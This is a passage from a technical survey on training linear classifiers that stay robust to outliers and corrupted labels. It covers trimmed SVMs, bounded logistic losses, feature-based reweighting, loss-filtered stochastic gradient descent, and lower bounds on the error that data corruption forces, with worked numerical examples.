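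For a fixed choice of discarded points, the length of the trained weight vector is proportional to the distance between two sets, one for each class. Each set contains the weighted averages of that class's remaining points, with a cap on the weight of any single point. Because of the cap, each average must include at least (ν − μ)m/2 of the m training points. Training discards the points whose removal makes the distance between the two sets as large as possible.

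Suppose the smaller class makes up a share r of the data, and an attacker replaces μm of its points with outliers that move off to infinity. Training may respond by discarding μm genuine points of the same class, which leaves (r − 2μ)m genuine ones. If these number at least (ν − μ)m/2, some average avoids the outliers altogether, and the distance stays bounded. If not, every average includes an outlier, and the weights go to infinity. The condition for safety is therefore

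ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ).

Kanamori and colleagues prove that when μ < r/2 and this condition holds, the weights stay bounded if up to a fraction μ of the points are replaced with any others. On some data sets, one more replacement can make the weights arbitrarily large, so the user sets the breakdown point by choosing μ. With classes of equal size, ν can be at most 70% when μ = 10% and at most 40% when μ = 20%. If the smaller class has 20% of the data, μ must stay below 10%. The intercept has the same breakdown point when the kernel is bounded. With an unbounded kernel, the proof of this also requires ν > 3μ.

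The share r refers to the clean data, which the user does not have. If at most a fraction μ̄ of the points are bad, r lies within μ̄ of the share in the observed data, and Kanamori and colleagues use this range to narrow the search for good settings. They also checked the condition on 200 points arranged in two spirals. When they violated it, the weights became very large and the worst test error was close to 50%.

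The theorem concerns the length of the weight vector, which does not determine any prediction by itself. The 100-point example shows how trimming affects the direction. If hinge training ignores the t points with the highest losses, then for any t up to 59 the rule withstands t added points at −1,000. Under the correct rule, trimming removes all of the added points and leaves a total loss of 40, while a wrong-side rule has a total loss of at least 100 − t. With t + 1 such points, one outlier remains in the sum and reverses the rule, just as a single outlier does under plain hinge loss.

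Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (*Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machines*, 2017) compared trimming with capped hinge loss and with an ordinary support vector machine. They changed some positive training labels to negative and measured the error on clean test data. The table gives the results for linear classifiers on a spam data set.

| Outliers in the training data | Trimmed SVM | Capped hinge loss | Ordinary SVM |
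|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 9.4% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 20.1% | 24.0% | 25.6% |

Trimming did not increase the error on the clean spam data, and it lowered the error by 5.5 percentage points when 15% of the labels were corrupted, but the error still more than doubled. On a smaller set of sonar signals, the three methods differed by less than two percentage points at every corruption level, well within the variation between random splits. These experiments change only labels, so they do not test the extreme outliers for which the theory predicts the largest gain.

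### Training can stop at the wrong minimum

The guarantees for capped and trimmed losses hold for the classifier with the lowest objective value overall. Training may not find it, because these objectives are not convex and can have several local minima.

With one outlier at −1,000 in the 100-point example and hinge loss capped at 2, the total loss is lowest at w = 1, where it is 42. But a simple training run that starts at w = 0 and moves downhill ends at w = −0.001, a local minimum with a total loss of 100.06. Near zero, the outlier's gradient has size 1,000, while the clean points' combined gradient has size 60 and points the other way. Starting from the ordinary hinge fit gives the same result, because that fit is already w = −0.001.

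Kanamori and colleagues train their classifier by repeating two steps. They discard the fraction μ of points with the lowest margins under the current rule, then solve a convex problem in which the discarded points enter only through a linear term. The objective never rises, and the procedure stops after finitely many rounds, but possibly at a poor solution. They compared it with a global search on simulated data and found it least reliable when the classes overlapped heavily. With ten features and a best possible error rate of 33%, one starting point led to a solution about as good as the global one in 16% to 46% of trials, depending on the settings. Ten starting points raised this to between 73% and 92%. When the best rule made almost no errors, one starting point was always enough.

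### Dropping extreme feature values from logistic regression

Another approach keeps the convex loss and removes harmful points before training. The weighted logistic estimator of Croux and colleagues gives weight 0 to any observation whose features lie too far from the bulk of the data and weight 1 to the rest.

Outliers distort the ordinary mean and covariance, so Croux and colleagues define the bulk of the data with the minimum covariance determinant estimator. It searches for the three quarters of the observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact subset. The mean and covariance of that subset give each observation a robust distance from the centre. The method drops an observation if its squared distance exceeds a cutoff that 2.5% of normal data would exceed. For two features the cutoff is 7.38, a distance of 2.7 standard deviations.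 The estimate of the bulk breaks down when more than about 25% of the points are bad.

In the simulation already described, with 11 bad leverage points added to 100 observations, the two fits compare as follows.

| | Ordinary fit, clean | Weighted fit, clean | Ordinary fit, 11 bad points | Weighted fit, 11 bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the first slope (true value 0.141) | 0.003 | 0.006 | −0.119 | −0.005 |
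| Mean squared error of the first slope | 0.0055 | 0.0103 | 0.0169 | 0.0083 |
| Original observations classified correctly | 63.8% | 63.4% | 59.4% | 63.5% |

The weighted fit removes nearly all the bias from the bad points, but on the clean data its mean squared error is almost twice that of the ordinary fit. Croux and colleagues expected dropping good leverage points, which are extreme but correctly classified, to do little harm because such points usually have tiny losses. But with slopes as small as 0.14, the model doesn't classify even distant points with confidence, and those points carry much of the information about the slopes.

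Dropping 2.5% of normal data would raise the mean squared error by only about 13%. The rest of the loss probably comes from the distances. The most compact three quarters of a normal sample with two features have 54% of the full variance. Without a correction for this, the cut-off discards about 14% of the clean points and 41% of the information on the slopes, which would raise the mean squared error by about 70%. The same effect would explain why the weighted fit is more accurate with the bad points than without them. With the bad points included, the compact subset is drawn from 111 points and has to cover more of the 100 clean ones, so its variance is larger and the cut-off discards fewer of them.

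Because the weights depend only on the features, the method does not downweight a point with ordinary features and a wrong label. An attacker can also place points just inside the cut-off. Against these points, the method works much like clipping, with a limit that it estimates from the data.

### Bounding the logistic loss without biasing it

Ana Bianco and Víctor Yohai proposed another robust logistic estimator in 1996. It starts from the logistic loss d of each point and replaces it with

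ρ(d) = d − d²/(2c) for d up to c, and c/2 beyond.

With c = ln 10, the loss stops growing once the model gives the observed label a probability below 10%. The bound alone would spoil the estimate, because it penalizes improbable labels too little. In the 100-point example, the 20 wrong points would then have so little influence that the weight would go to infinity.

The estimator therefore adds a correction for each point that depends on its features but not its label. If F is the fitted probability of the label +1, the correction is G(F) + G(1 − F), where G(t) is the integral of ρ′(−ln u) for u from 0 to t. With this correction, the estimate approaches the true weights as the sample grows, if the logistic model holds. In the example, the clean weight is again ln 4 = 1.386. Adding a point at −30 leaves it at 1.386, but the ordinary logistic weight falls to 0.086.

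The protection is limited, since eleven points at −10,000 reverse the rule, fewer than with hinge loss capped at 2. On the clean data, the objective is 81.45 for the correct rule and 94.04 for a weight just below zero, and each far outlier adds 1.15 to the first figure relative to the second. Training is again non-convex. The bound also does not protect against far-out points near the boundary, which is why Joossens found that the features need weights too.

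### Weights that limit the bad points' total pull

Talwar's guarantee for plain hinge loss holds only when the share of arbitrary bad points is at most proportional to the separation margin γ, because those points can all pull the classifier in the same direction. Jie Shen's *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* prevents this by giving each training point a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1 before minimising the weighted hinge loss.

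Ideally the bad points would get weight zero, but nobody knows which they are. Shen uses the fact that bad points pulling together along a direction u must also make the data unusually spread out along u. After removing points with very long feature vectors, the method looks for weights that satisfy two conditions:

- the weights sum to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is an upper limit on the share of bad points;
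- for every direction u of length 1, the average of qᵢ(u·xᵢ)² is at most σ̄², a limit that the clean data meet.

These conditions form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of qᵢ|u·xᵢ| over the bad points is at most the square root of their total weight times the square root of the sum of qᵢ(u·xᵢ)². The total weight is at most ξn and the sum of qᵢ(u·xᵢ)² is at most nσ̄², so the total pull of the bad points is at most σ̄√ξ·n.

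Suppose there are 10,000 features, clean vectors of length about 1 and σ̄ = 0.02. If 1% of the points are bad and all pull the same way, their pull can reach 0.01n without weights but is at most 0.002n with them. With a hundred times as many features, σ̄ and the bound with weights shrink tenfold. The smallest margin the theorem allows also shrinks tenfold, and so does the pull of the clean points around any given point. The share of bad points the method tolerates therefore does not depend on the number of features.

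Both stages are convex or linear, so neither can get stuck in a poor local minimum. The drawbacks are the assumptions and the constants. The clean data must come from at most 64 equally common log-concave clusters with little spread in any direction, and the separation margin must be at least 16 ln(2/ε)/√d, where ε is the target error and d is the number of features.

The tolerated noise rate is 2⁻³², or about one point in 4.3 billion. For 1,000 features, an error target of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 14 trillion training points, of which roughly 3,300 may be bad. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, and the last inequality in the proof would allow at least ten times as much noise. But Shen states that this approach cannot tolerate noise rates close to 50%.

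### What a variance check cannot detect

In the 100-point example, the method limits the effect of one extreme point but can fail against 25 moderate ones. The clean points have an average square of 1. Suppose the limit σ̄² is 2. A point at −1,000 can then have a weight of at most about 0.0002, and its pull of 0.2 is negligible against the clean sum of 60. But adding 25 points at −2.45 raises the average square only to 2, so all weights can stay at 1. The bad points' total pull of 61 then exceeds the clean sum and reverses the rule.

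Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, measures this weakness in general. A variance check uses only the mean and second moment. A group of bad points goes undetected if some distribution that matches the clean data on the checked moments could have that much mass in the same place. The Christoffel function gives the largest such mass, which for a variance check is 1/(1 + c²) at c standard deviations from the mean. A group of 1% can therefore go undetected just under 10 standard deviations out, and a smaller group can go undetected further out. For normal data, also checking the third and fourth moments reduces the mass that can go undetected at 10 standard deviations to 0.02%.

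Li uses this to prove a lower bound for Shen's type of weighting. The clean data in the construction include two small clusters, far out on opposite sides, that together hold a share 2η. The attacker adds a share η of bad points drawn from the same clusters. A weighting that ignores the labels cannot distinguish the bad points from the clean ones in these clusters, so on average the bad points keep at least a third of their pull, about √η·σn/3, where σ is the spread that the variance check permits. A method that checks only variances therefore cannot avoid the √ξ in Shen's bound.

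Checking moments up to order 2t lowers the bound on the pull from order √η to order η^(1 − 1/(2t)). When 1% of the points are bad, this factor falls from 0.1 with variances to 0.032 with fourth moments. But the constant in the bound grows in proportion to t, and the running time grows as n to a power proportional to t. Li calls the gain modest, because the tolerated share of bad points cannot exceed a quarter of the density of the slabs in Talwar's condition.

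Li also argues that the fourth-moment check succeeds on the two-cluster data where the variance check fails. This is less clear, because the clean clusters inflate the fourth moment as much as the bad points do, so a check strict enough to remove the bad points would also discard the clean ones.

A second barrier concerns the margin Shen requires, which must grow as the target error shrinks, even though the margin is a property of the data and the user chooses the target. Li proves that any method that verifies the density of the slabs from moments alone must either use moments of order log(1/ε) or require a wider margin. Shen's proof instead gets the density from the assumption that the clusters are log-concave, so this barrier does not by itself show that Shen's margin is necessary. Both barriers apply only to this family of methods, not to other learners such as those that repeatedly narrow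 the data to a band around the current boundary.

### Filtering by loss at every step

Reweighting can also happen during training. The usual procedure updates the classifier on one random point at a time. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, instead draw k points at each step, keep the fraction q with the lowest current losses, and update on one of these at random. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary training, and keeping only the point with the lowest loss gives an older method that often stalls because it keeps choosing points the classifier already fits.

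Their convergence theorem rarely applies to classifiers. It requires a single weight vector at which every clean point has zero loss, and logistic loss is never zero. Hinge loss can be zero on all clean points only if some linear rule separates them. The theorem also requires k to be more than twice the total number of outliers, so with 100 outliers each update involves computing more than 200 losses. A second result allows a smaller k, with a convergence rate that depends on the chance of choosing an outlier.

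The evidence for classifiers is experimental. On logistic regression and hinge loss with a penalty, intermediate values of q often beat both extremes, and the best q was often close to the share of clean data. In the 100-point example, every point has the same loss at w = 0, however extreme it is, so the filter offers no protection at the first step. Once the weight is positive, the filter tends to exclude the 20 clean points on the wrong side. The logistic weight then grows past ln 4, which makes the predictions overconfident but doesn't change the decisions.

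### The error no learner can avoid

Some corruption defeats every method. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training points are corrupted, and the 900 clean ones form two clusters, A with 800 points and B with 100. The correct label for A is positive, but the correct label for B could be positive or negative. In either case, the attacker places the 100 corrupted points in B with the wrong label. The learner then receives the same data in both cases: 800 positive points in A, and 100 positive and 100 negative points in B.

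A learner that always labels B the same way is wrong on all of B under one of the two truths, which is an error of 100/900, or 11.1%. A learner that tosses a coin has an expected error of 5.6% under both. For a corrupted share η, the expected error under the worse truth is at least

η / (2(1 − η)),

which is slightly more than η/2. Li proves that this limit survives when the clusters are log-concave and both possible rules keep a margin from every clean point, so a margin alone does not remove it. Li also credits a 2026 paper by Guy Blanc with a randomised learner that attains it.

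A margin helps when the data have few clusters. A rule that keeps its margin from every clean point cannot cut through a cluster, so two such rules can disagree only on whole clusters. With K equally common clusters, any disagreement covers at least 1/K of the clean data. The attacker must match that share with contrary labels, which requires η/(1 − η) to be at least 1/K. With Shen's maximum of 64 clusters, the construction is impossible when less than 1.5% of the data are corrupted.

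Convex training can fall far short of this limit. On the earlier data set of 900 common and 100 rare points, eleven bad points were enough to make hinge loss fail, while a learner that minimised the number of mistakes would have kept the correct rule until there were as many bad points as rare ones.
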